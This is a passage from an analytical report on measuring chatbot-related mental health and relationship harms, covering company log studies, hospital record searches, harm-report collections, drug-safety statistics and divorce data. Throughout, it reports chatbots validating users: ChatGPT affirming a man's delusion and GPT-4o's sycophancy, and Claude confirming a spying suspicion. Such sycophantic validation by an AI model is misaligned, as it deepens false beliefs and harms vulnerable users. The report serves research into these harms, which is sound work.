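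Outsiders can look for missed cases by planting conversations whose content they know. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes an October 2026 test in which testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's account. No parent received an alert. OpenAI disputed the result, saying that alerts can take hours to become active and that most of the tests may have ended before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. The testers replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Parental alerts are a different system from the labels behind OpenAI's prevalence figures, so the test does not show how many cases those labels miss. A larger test of the labels themselves could provide an estimate.

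### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Distress is only one thing to look for. The husband who asks a chatbot whether his wife is being unreasonable may show none, yet come away with a worse picture of his marriage. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this kind of influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

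They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The study has a label for each:

- **Reality distortion potential.** For example, a user suspects that colleagues are spying on him, and Claude confirms it.
- **Value judgement distortion potential.** A user lets Claude decide whether her partner is a bad person.
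- **Action distortion potential.** A user asks Claude to write a break-up message and sends it unchanged.

Each label has four levels, from none to severe. Four more labels cover conditions that might make influence more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment to the chatbot, reliance on it, and treating it as an authority.

A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest. The researchers compared the larger model's grades with human grades and found that over 95 percent were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that graded every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe".

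Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The other two severe labels were rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability was more common, appearing in about 1 in 300.

The overall rate hides large differences between topics. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 percent in software development. Software made up about 40 percent of all conversations, so if many programmers left for a rival product, Claude's overall rate would rise even if the remaining conversations stayed the same. An analyst should therefore track each topic separately.

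Most conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential seemed to escalate. Users sought confirmation, received it and built on it. This resembles the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues simulated, but with real users. However, the sample again leaves out suspicions that faded after a sensible reply.

### Potential harm and actual harm

All of these labels measure *potential*, in the same sense that a doctor can have power over a patient without abusing it. A request for a break-up message might come from someone who has wanted to leave for years but writes badly. To know whether Claude had led that person astray, the researchers would need to know what the person valued and what happened after the message was sent. They could seldom learn either from a transcript, and the study examined each conversation on its own.

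Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm within the conversations. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048 percent. Signs that a user regretted an action taken on Claude's guidance, or recognised it as out of character, appeared in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent romantic or family messages that Claude drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but at rates this low, even a few false flags per 10,000 conversations would inflate the estimates.

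The researchers also looked at trends. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and then fell.

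The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and a new model would more likely cause a sudden jump. A shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or better models may have given people fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those they rated. In that case, the rate would have risen even if general use had not changed, and the data cannot rule this out.

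User ratings can reveal harm that people notice, but they could be misleading about distorted beliefs. Conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, while conversations with signs of regret received a lower share. The same caution applies to evidence of benefit. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of young Americans, reported that 91.7 percent of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it at least somewhat helpful. This is some evidence of benefit, but users might rate flattering answers just as highly.

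### How definitions change the numbers

Estimates of how much ChatGPT use is personal enough to affect a marriage vary. *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, an article from the United Nations University, puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9 percent of messages, and games and role-play at 0.4 percent. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* covers the same research but sorts use differently, classing 11 percent as "expressing", which usually involves personal reflection, exploration or play. The New York Times reported in November 2026 on an internal OpenAI document that put life advice at about 15 percent of chats, half of it about relationships. That would make relationships alone about 7.5 percent of chats, about four times the published share for relationships and personal reflection together.

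These figures do not necessarily contradict each other. One is based on messages and another on chats, and a chat about a holiday may contain a single message about a quarrel. A request for help wording an apology to a spouse could be classed as writing in one scheme and as relationship advice in another. Use may also have changed between the two analyses.

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured share of mental health conversations depends on the definition, using the same set of conversations throughout. According to epocrates' summary for clinicians, *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), the researchers ran one classifier on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to make public. The share was 0.21 percent when they counted only conversations in which an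 identifiable real person sought help for a psychological problem. It was about 23 times higher, at 4.90 percent, when they included any conversation with mental health content, such as a student's essay on depression.

Both shares are uncertain. On 370 conversations labelled by people, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. If that specificity held for all 620,699 conversations, the classifier would wrongly flag about 5 percent of them, as much as the entire broad estimate. It may well have done better on ordinary conversations than on those 370, but even a low rate of false flags could distort shares this small.

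McBain and colleagues propose that future studies separately report crises, requests for clinical help and everyday emotional talk. This would help because an increase in crises would need urgent attention, while an increase in everyday emotional talk could be harmless or even beneficial.

The share of people who use chatbots for mental health can be much larger than the share of conversations about it. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which estimates of the share of AI users who use it for mental health ranged from 3 to 70 percent. In the survey of young Americans, 19.2 percent had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 42.8 percent of that group, or about 8 in every 100 young people, did so at least monthly. If each of the 100 had 50 conversations a month, and those 8 had one each about mental health, the share of conversations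 would be 8 in 5,000, or 0.16 percent, which is close to the 0.21 percent figure. The exposed share p in the dilution formula is a share of people, so using a share of conversations or messages instead could make the expected effect on a population far too small.

### What the logs leave out

The most serious gap in usage data is the lack of information about users' lives outside the chat. A log may contain a user's plan to leave a husband, but not whether the user left or whether leaving was wise. Companies may also lack basic facts about their users. For instance, Phang and colleagues note that ChatGPT did not collect users' gender, which makes it harder to compare similar users.

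People who stop using a chatbot disappear from its logs, whatever their reason. In the earlier table, 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. If 200 of those 700 stop using the chatbot, the rate falls from 0.07 to 0.05 percent, whether they stopped because they recovered or because they are in hospital.

Some users move to rival products. If a company makes its chatbot less affectionate, signs of attachment in its data may decline because the change helped users, or because the most attached users left for a companion app. Only comparable figures from several companies could show which happened. Sharma and colleagues published their definitions and prompts so that other companies can apply the same labels, but companies' figures could still differ because their chatbots attract different people.

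Changes to the chatbot or the classifier can also make usage data hard to compare over time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, a little over three weeks before it published its distress estimates. Such a change can affect what users write as well as what the chatbot replies. For example, a frightened user who gets a calming answer may write fewer frightened messages that week. The classifier also changes, and OpenAI cautions that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones.

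When a company changes its classifier, an analyst can run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a few months and measure the difference. To apply the new version to earlier periods, the company must have kept a sample of old conversations, which conflicts with deleting them for privacy. A change of chatbot model is harder to correct for, because nobody can know how last year's users would have responded to this year's replies.

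### Which signals might come first

Some warning signs could appear long before anyone mentions a harm such as a divorce or a delusion. The simplest is length of use, which a company can measure without reading conversations. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI's first figures for teenagers, from October 2026. Fewer than 2 percent of the teenagers used ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break.

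A low average can be reassuring but not very informative. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports a study of children and teenagers who used generative AI apps for an average of 2.37 minutes a day, but a median of only 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. A few heavy users accounted for most of the average, and an investigator would want to know whether that group is growing.

According to 凤凰网, OpenAI also reported that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or left within five minutes. The company offered this as evidence that its measures work. Some of these teenagers would have paused or left anyway, and nobody can tell how many without a comparison group that did not see the reminder.

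In a four-week trial that accompanied the log study by Phang and colleagues, the participants who spent the most time using ChatGPT reported more emotional dependence and less contact with other people by the end. However, participants chose how long to use it, so a worsening social life could have led to longer use. The trial also measured use and outcomes over the same four weeks. To be a leading indicator, heavy use in the first week would need to predict a decline by the fourth, even among people who were equally lonely at the start.

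Night-time use is almost as easy to measure. In the study that Contemporary Pediatrics describes, 12.5 percent of participants used generative AI apps at night. This figure doesn't show the effects of night-time use. Insomnia could also explain a link between night-time use and depression, since it can keep people up with their phones and precede depression. A change in one person's habits, such as a daytime user starting to write at 3 a.m., might be more informative than how much that person uses chatbots at night.

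Repeated reassurance-seeking is closer to the harm itself. Sharma and colleagues found long conversations in which users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them, and accepted the answers. Users asked for such verdicts in nearly all conversations with moderate or severe value judgement distortion potential, but this is partly true by definition, because the label is meant to identify people who hand their judgements to the chatbot. The researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next, so they could not tell whether someone sought reassurance on one bad evening or habitually over months.

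Neither company's log studies tracked whether users later separated from a partner, received a diagnosis or left a debt unpaid. A direct test would record how often consenting users sought reassurance about their partner in January, then ask them in July whether they were still together. It would check whether the January counts improved predictions based on how unhappy the users already were. If they did, the counts could help a company offer support early. They would be evidence of diffuse harm only if the chatbot's replies had made separation more likely. Showing that would require comparing these couples with similar couples who received different replies or none.

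## Clinical records, referrals and case reports

Health services record whether a troubled user went on to need treatment, which company logs leave out. In a country with public healthcare, these records cover most people who become seriously ill, but chatbot use appears in them only if somebody wrote it down.

### From symptom to diagnostic code

A person developing psychosis usually reaches a psychiatrist through a family doctor's referral or an emergency department. Staff write free-text notes along the way. Someone eventually assigns a standard diagnostic code, and official statistics are mostly counts of these codes.

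Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. He then slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT, which affirmed that he was having a spiritual awakening. His partner and a friend went with him to an emergency department, where he refused an antipsychotic, citing the chatbot's advice. Doctors detained him, and his care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". The diagnosis was a substance-induced manic episode with psychotic features. That is probably right, since Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the likelier cause, but a count of diagnostic codes would include this only as a drug case and miss the chatbot's involvement.

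*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who became delusional while using a chatbot. Her discharge diagnosis was "unspecified psychosis", an even less informative code.

Information about chatbot use can also be lost much earlier. Some people never see a doctor. Others see one but don't mention the chatbot, or mention it without saying what they told it, which the literature review *The Parallel Consultation* calls a disclosure gap. A busy clinician may hear about the chatbot but leave it out of the notes. Researchers therefore have to search the free text of medical records, and they find only the chatbot use that patients disclosed and clinicians wrote down.

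### The Central Denmark study

*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, a study from Aarhus University, was the first large search of this kind. It covered the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million people. Between September 2022 and June 2025, 53,974 patients had contact with these services, and staff wrote 10.7 million notes about them.

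The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each, generated with ChatGPT. Only 181 notes, from 126 patients, contained any of these terms. Two researchers independently read each note for any sign that a chatbot might have contributed to a patient's symptoms, including compulsive checking and questions about suicide methods. They settled disagreements by discussion.

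They found possible harm in 38 patients. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. Mania, obsessions, depression and several other categories had fewer than five patients each, and the researchers withheld the exact numbers to prevent identification. They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to understand a diagnosis, talk through problems or feel less lonely. Another 20 had used them for practical tasks.

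These numbers do not give an incidence rate, which is the number of new cases divided by the number of people at risk. The 38 patients are an undercount, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and a note that named only Gemini or Character.AI would not have matched. The number at risk is also unknown, because the records don't show how many of the 53,974 patients used a chatbot, though it was probably far more than 126, or 0.23 percent. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of a German outpatient clinic, cites surveys in which roughly 25 to 50 percent of respondents had used chatbots for their mental health. Those surveys covered the general public or existing chatbot users, but even if only 10 percent of the Danish patients had used one, the notes would have missed more than 97 percent of them.

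The counterfactual is missing too. A patient whose delusions involved ChatGPT might have had equally severe delusions about the television.

### How recorded cases can rise without more harm

Matching notes became more frequent over the Danish study period. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that part of the increase probably came from greater awareness among staff. He also thinks that the study found only the tip of the iceberg. Both can be true, as a simple formula shows:

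recorded cases = patients × share using chatbots × share of users harmed × share of harm written down

A hypothetical clinic has 10,000 patients. In the first year, 10 percent use chatbots, 1 percent of those users come to harm, and staff record a fifth of the harm, which gives two recorded cases. Two years later, 20 percent use chatbots, the risk per user is still 1 percent, and staff record two fifths of the harm, which gives eight. Recorded cases have quadrupled, although the number of people harmed has only doubled, from 10 to 20.

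Counting harmless mentions of chatbots in clinical notes can partly check whether staff are just recording chatbot use more often. If they are, notes about recipes and study help should increase as fast as notes about delusions. But news coverage of "AI psychosis" could make staff look specifically for delusions, and then notes about delusions would increase faster even if the risk stayed the same.

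Clinicians' own impressions have the same weakness. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society survey of 197 practitioners, who had seen a 49 percent rise within a year in patients using AI for support. Seven in ten were somewhat or very concerned about this, and concerned practitioners may well ask about it more often.

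### The Vanderbilt study

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to mid-April 2026. Of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, they identified 73 with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their records. Chatbot use seemed to have worsened the psychosis in 28 of these patients, which the study defined as AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and the other 17 had used chatbots in neutral ways.

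The researchers also classified how the chatbot was involved. It seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 AI psychosis cases, was the subject of the delusion in six, and seemed to set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

Seventeen of the 28 patients (60.7 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 17.6 percent of the neutral group. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. This is plausible, but record-keeping could produce the same pattern. Staff ask at length about changes in a patient's life during a first episode, while someone who has been ill for ten years has had many routine appointments at which a harmless remark about ChatGPT could enter the notes. The first-episode patients had also not necessarily been well before, since 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication.

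The 28 patients are 0.013 percent of everyone who received mental health care at the centre. Bergson and colleagues write that this converges with OpenAI's rates of possible psychosis or mania. The resemblance means little, because the hospital figure covers patients at one centre over more than three years, while OpenAI's rates cover possible signs in a week of ChatGPT use.

According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the clinicians searched the records because they had noticed more patients with AI-related delusions. Staff were therefore already alert to the problem, and a hospital that studies its own records after noticing a cluster probably has more cases than a typical one.

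### GPT-4o, or more users

Staff documented 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model later criticised for sycophancy. The study's June 2026 preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, highlighted this timing in its interpretation. The published version adds that the design cannot establish causation.

Growth in use provides a rough test of the timing. About 57 percent of the study period came after GPT-4o's release, so if cases had arrived at a constant rate, 16 of the 28 would have fallen in that part. But Mengesha and colleagues estimated that weekly chatbot users in the United States rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. If use grew steadily from zero in December 2022 to the first figure, then steadily to the second, and stayed level in early 2026, about 90 percent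 of all use in the study period came after the release.

| Assumption | Expected cases after release, of 28 |
|---|---|
| Same number of cases every month | 16 |
| Cases in proportion to chatbot use | 25 |
| As above, but GPT-4o's release doubles the risk per user | 26 or 27 |
| Actual number | 24 |

Growth in use is enough to explain the timing, even without the extra attention clinicians were paying by 2026. But the result does not rule out a contribution from GPT-4o, because 28 cases are too few to distinguish an expected 25 from an expected 26 or 27. Records of which product patients used are also incomplete, with ChatGPT identified in only 15 cases.

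The better evidence against GPT-4o comes from simulations, cited by Bergson and colleagues, in which it did particularly badly in long conversations. A convincing test in patient records would need the date when symptoms began and the model each patient was using. If GPT-4o was the cause, cases per user should have risen when it was released and fallen when people moved to other models.

### Reports from users and families

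Support groups may hear from people who never reach a hospital. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (September 2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted between August 2025 and February 2026 through the online form of the Human Line Project, a group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. Of these accounts, 95 were first-hand and 90 came from relatives, partners, friends or others.

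Clinically experienced raters judged that delusions were present in 102 of the 185 accounts, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those 102. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Across all 185 accounts, 57 percent described isolation, 33 percent a relationship breakdown, 17 percent a lost job and 9 percent a financial loss. Four of the second-hand accounts described a suicide.

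Only 55 accounts, or 30 percent, mentioned that the person had seen a health professional, and 39 mentioned a hospital admission. Some people may have left these details out, but a search of hospital notes would probably miss many such cases.

First-hand and second-hand accounts differ greatly. Isolation appeared in 84 percent of second-hand accounts but only 31 percent of first-hand ones, and loss of insight appeared in 60 percent and 22 percent respectively. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in the middle of a delusion often cannot recognise it, and that relatives may report mainly the most severe cases.

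In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, harm began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT memory across conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. The dates therefore fit a product effect better than Vanderbilt's do. However, the form opened in August 2025. People tend to report recent events, and many whose trouble began late in the year may not have been ready to report it by February. A form open for those months would probably collect a cluster of cases from mid-2025 even if the product changes had no effect.

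Like other collections of cases, these accounts cannot show how common the harm is. Press reports have the added problem that many cover the same case. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviewed 71 articles and found only 36 separate cases.

### What drug-safety monitoring can offer

Medicines regulators have long worked with incomplete, self-selected reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Analysts search these reports for unusual combinations of drug and symptom. For example, *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State* used 15.4 million American reports, of which 11,698 concerned mania or its milder form, hypomania.

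One standard tool is the *proportional reporting ratio*, or PRR. It compares how large a share of one drug's reports concerns a given symptom with the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

In this invented example, the letters refer to the cells of the table:

| | Mania | Other side effects | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 40 | b = 1,960 | 2,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,500 | d = 497,500 | 500,000 |

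Mania accounts for 2 percent of the reports on drug X and 0.5 percent of those on other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 4. Mania is therefore overrepresented in the drug's reports and someone should investigate, but a PRR of 4 does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk of mania.

*Neuropsychiatric adverse events associated with Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists* studies a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs. It uses the reporting odds ratio, (a × d) / (b × c), which is similar to the PRR. It counts a signal only when there are at least three reports and the 95 percent confidence interval is entirely above 1. The odds ratio in the example is 4.06 and easily meets these criteria.

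The PRR is useful because it can be calculated without knowing how many people take the drug. If people report only one in twenty side effects of every kind, the missing reports cancel out. But publicity distorts the ratio if it affects reporting of one symptom more than others. If a television programme about drug X and mania doubled the mania reports to 80, the PRR would rise to 7.8, although the drug would be no more dangerous than before.

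Most of the data the method needs are missing for chatbots. The Human Line Project asks for accounts of harm to mental health, so it has almost no reports for the "other side effects" column. There is also no obvious equivalent of "all other drugs". Analysts could compare ChatGPT with other chatbots, but if all of them caused delusions equally often, every PRR would be 1 and the method would not detect the harm. A useful register would have to collect complaints of many kinds, from eye strain to overspending, about search engines, games and social media as well as chatbots.

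Even then, to follow up a signal, analysts would want to know how many people use each chatbot and for how long. ChatGPT featured in 68 percent of the 185 accounts and Character.AI in 8 percent, but analysts can't tell which is riskier without those usage figures. Prescription records can help provide such figures for medicines, but only the companies have them for chatbots.

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) argues that official recognition of AI-associated psychosis would help regulators such as Britain's medicines agency start logging cases. Logging would at least make the reports consistent in form, but recognition would also bring publicity, so the first few years of counts would be hard to interpret.

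### Asking every patient the same question

A better design would start with standard questions at intake. Before making a diagnosis, staff would ask every new patient how often they talk to a chatbot about personal matters, which one they use and how long their longest recent session was. Staff would record every answer, including "never". If the questions aren't routine, staff will mostly ask patients who already seem to have unusual beliefs about computers. Bergson and colleagues think routine assessment of this kind is warranted.

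*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* suggests that a fuller conversation could cover why the patient uses AI, how attached they are to it, whether it affects their grip on reality or their safety, and how it affects their daily life. This is far more useful than a note saying "uses ChatGPT", which could describe either harmless or harmful use. For counting, though, a few fixed answers in a database field are better than a detailed written account, because software can add them up without interpreting text.

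The second requirement is a fixed case definition. The Danish researchers counted any possible contribution to any symptom, while those at Vanderbilt counted only worsened psychosis, so their totals of 38 and 28 are not comparable. Judgements differ even with a shared definition. The raters of the 185 accounts initially agreed only 71 percent of the time on whether delusions were present, with a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Hiding the dates of the notes from raters would also help, since a rater who expects more cases after a model's release may be more likely to identify them.

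Third, the service should track all referrals for psychosis, self-harm and eating disorders, whether or not anyone mentions a chatbot. Suppose a service receives 50 psychosis referrals a month, and the number that mention a chatbot rises from one to eight. If the total stays at 50, the most likely explanation is that staff are asking about chatbots more often or that people who would have fallen ill anyway now use them. If the total rises to 57 and stays there, chatbots may be adding cases. A region's total has to rise by about 10 percent in a year to stand out from chance, so this measure can miss smaller increases, but staff awareness distorts it much less than it distorts mentions.

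Much of the data collection needed to study these harms is already in place. England and Wales have a national audit of early psychosis care that uses routine data on more than 15,600 people, according to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Early intervention in psychosis* (2026). If the audit added one question about chatbot use and a tenth of those people turned out to be heavy users, researchers could follow about 1,560 of them and compare their recovery with that of the rest. In London, the mental health trust South London and Maudsley has registered a study of chatbot mentions in its records, including a review of patients with psychosis, though the study will depend on what staff happened to write down.

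### Rates since chatbots arrived

As of December 2026, no registry or time-series study appears to have tested whether chatbots have changed the rates of psychosis, self-harm or eating disorders. But some general statistics cover the relevant years, and the best of them show no large rise in suicide attempts.

Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, analysed 527 million American emergency visits from 2021 to 2025 but did not examine chatbots. The rate of suspected suicide attempts fell 7.0 percent, from 16.6 to 15.5 per 10,000 visits. It fell 20.8 percent among people aged 12 to 17 and rose most among people over 55, who are not the heaviest users of chatbots.

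The figures for people aged 18 to 25 are the most relevant, because young adults use chatbots heavily. Their rate was 33.9 per 10,000 visits in 2022 and 33.7 in 2025. If chatbots raised the risk of a suicide attempt by 30 percent for the one in five young adults who turn to them for emotional support, the group's rate would rise by 6 percent, according to the dilution formula. No such rise appeared, although an improvement for some other reason could have hidden it. The fall among teenagers is not evidence that chatbots protected them, because it began in 2022, from a high point during the pandemic.

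Among those aged 12 to 17, the rate of suspected attempts rose from 73.3 per 10,000 emergency visits in 2024 to 78.9 in 2025, or nearly 8 percent. The number of suspected attempts rose by only about 2 percent. The rate rose mostly because teenagers made fewer emergency visits overall.

The longest relevant data series on psychosis is from Ontario. University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis* reports that new diagnoses of psychotic disorders at ages 14 to 20 rose by 60 percent. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *The incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts*, the data run from 1992 to the end of 2023, so they cover only about a year of ChatGPT and cannot show its effect. They do show that a rise in psychosis among young people between 2016 and 2026 may be the continuation of an older trend.

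The American emergency-visit system provides more current figures. It usually receives data within a day and tracks schizophrenia and related disorders whether or not a patient mentions a chatbot. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Mental health ED visits on the rise in 2026* reports that visits related to mental health rose almost 4 percent in three months, from 5,129 per 100,000 in January to 5,328 in April. But CDC's *Mental Health-Related Emergency Department Visits* describes increases among young people during school terms, including in spring, so the rise may be partly seasonal. A fairer comparison would set April 2026 against earlier Aprils, including several before ChatGPT's release.

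## Divorce filings and earlier signs of strain in relationships

Every legal divorce leaves a court record, so divorce figures, unlike clinical ones, do not depend on someone mentioning a chatbot. But the records contain few details. For England and Wales, ONS receives the date of the marriage, the date of the final order, the type of partnership and whether one or both spouses applied. The records include nothing about chatbots, and couples have not had to give details of their children since 2014. Scotland still publishes divorces by age and Northern Ireland by council district, so analysts could compare age groups or areas there, though with far fewer divorces.

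Until 2022, spouses in England and Wales had to state a ground for divorce, but new applications state none. The most common ground was "unreasonable behaviour", which accounted for 57.5 percent of the opposite-sex divorces that courts completed under the old law in 2023, according to the ONS. That category might have included divorces over a husband spending every evening with a chatbot, but it might also have included divorces over drinking.

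Whether spouses apply for divorce jointly or alone is a weak sign of how well they were getting on. If chatbots were turning partners against each other, sole applications might become more common. Instead, Ministry of Justice figures show that their share fell by 2 percentage points in a year, to 73 percent in the last quarter of 2025. However, joint applications have been possible only since 2022, so the fall may reflect more couples learning about them.

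### From the first quarrel to the published figure

Divorce applicants in England and Wales must wait at least 20 weeks before they can ask for a conditional order, the first of two orders that end a marriage. In the last quarter of 2025, the median time from application to the final order was 38 weeks. Some very old cases raised the mean to 65 weeks.

The couple in this example are invented, but the court and publication delays are realistic:

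| Date | Event | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | They start quarrelling over a chatbot's advice | Nowhere |
| January 2024 | They separate | Perhaps a change of address |
| July 2024 | One of them applies for divorce | Quarterly court figures, about December 2024 |
| March 2025 | The court makes the final order | ONS annual figures, September 2026 |

The annual figures can take even longer. ONS held back the 2024 figures and published them with those for 2025, so a divorce that became final in March 2024 did not appear in the figures until September 2026. ONS plans to publish future figures 9 to 12 months after the end of each year. Even on that schedule, applications are the better indicator, because they come before court delays and the Ministry of Justice publishes them within about three months.

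Divorce applications fell 1 percent in 2025, to 109,184, and fell to 28,632 in the first quarter of 2026, 5 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Justice. This is only weak evidence against harm, because a serious effect on a small share of couples would barely change the total.

### A new law seven months before ChatGPT

No-fault divorce took effect in England and Wales on 6 April 2022, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. PAM Insight's *Divorces plummet by 29.5 percent following mandatory waiting period introduction* gives figures that add up to 80,057 divorces in 2022, down from about 113,500 in 2021. In 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, there were 102,678.

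Divorces rose by 22,621 from 2022 to 2023, but the 2023 total was still about 10 percent lower than in 2021. Neither comparison is a fair test of whether chatbots harm or save marriages, because the new waiting periods pushed some divorces out of 2022, and the 2021 total probably included some that the pandemic had delayed from 2020. Marriage Foundation's *No boom in no fault divorces* (2025) finds signs that couples also postponed applying from late 2021 until the new law was in force. The foundation, which campaigns for marriage, saw no other change in the trend of applications up to the end of 2024.

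Scotland has its own divorce law, so comparing it with England could help an analyst estimate how much the English reform alone changed the divorce figures. Scotland cannot serve as a comparison group for measuring the effects of chatbots, because Scots could use ChatGPT too.

Smaller breaks in the data are easier to miss. Courts did not process a backlog of 2017 petitions until 2018, which lowered the number of divorces in 2018 and raised it in 2019. ONS has also changed how it calculates divorce rates. Christian Today's *ONS figures show 'good' outlook for married couples* gives a rate of 8.4 per 1,000 for 2025, slightly below the 8.6 that ONS originally published for men in 2023. But ONS warns against comparing its new tables with those from earlier years, so the difference may not be a real fall.

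### Money, housing and falling marriage rates

Forshaw (2026) reports in *The 13-year itch* that couples who divorced in 2025 had typically been married for 13 years, the longest on record, and links this partly to a bleak financial outlook. If couples stay together because they cannot afford two homes, chatbots could make more people want to leave without any increase in filings.

The Coalition for Marriage, a campaign group quoted by Christian Today, disputes the financial explanation. It points out that early divorce has been falling, in good economic times and bad, starting with couples who married in the mid-1990s. Official figures support the long-term trend. Of couples who married in 1998, 23.6 percent had divorced by their tenth anniversary, compared with 16.8 percent of those who married in 2013. These figures do not rule out a smaller effect of housing costs in recent years.

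Other countries' figures suggest that local causes matter a lot. Divorces rose by 4.1 percent in Australia in 2025, The New Daily reported, but fell by 2.7 percent in Spain, to 80,785 (Europa Press, *Los divorcios bajan un 2,7% en 2025*, 2026). People in both countries had been using chatbots for about three years by then.

A smaller share of adults is now at risk of divorce. ONS's *Population estimates by marital status and living arrangements, England and Wales* (2026) shows that the share who were married or in a civil partnership fell from 52.3 percent in 2015 to 51.1 percent in 2025. Living together without marrying has become more common, according to Family Law's *Marriage rates continue to decline as cohabitation becomes more common*. Divorce figures do not include separations of unmarried couples.

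Divorce filings don't capture breakups between unmarried couples. This is a serious gap because young adults are especially likely to turn to chatbots for emotional support, and most of them are unmarried. In 2022, the median age at marriage in opposite-sex couples was 34.8 for men and 32.9 for women, and 90 percent of these couples had lived together first. If chatbots led the least happy couples to separate before marrying, divorces could fall some years later.

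### The Facebook precedent

Researchers have already tried to link a new technology to divorce. *Social network sites, marriage well-being and divorce* (Valenzuela et al., 2014) compared the spread of Facebook across American states between 2008 and 2010 with changes in their divorce rates. The study used *fixed effects*, which compare each state with itself over time, so that lasting differences between states, such as how religious they are, don't distort the results. It also adjusted for economic and social conditions that changed during those years.

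Pursuit's *High Social Media Usage Linked to Divorce* quotes the main estimate, that a 20 percent annual increase in the share of a state's population with a Facebook account was associated with a 2.18 percent increase in the divorce rate. For example, if the share rose from 30 to 36 percent, a divorce rate of 4 per 1,000 would be expected to rise to about 4.09. In a separate survey of 1,160 married people, those who spent more time on social media were less happy in their marriages.

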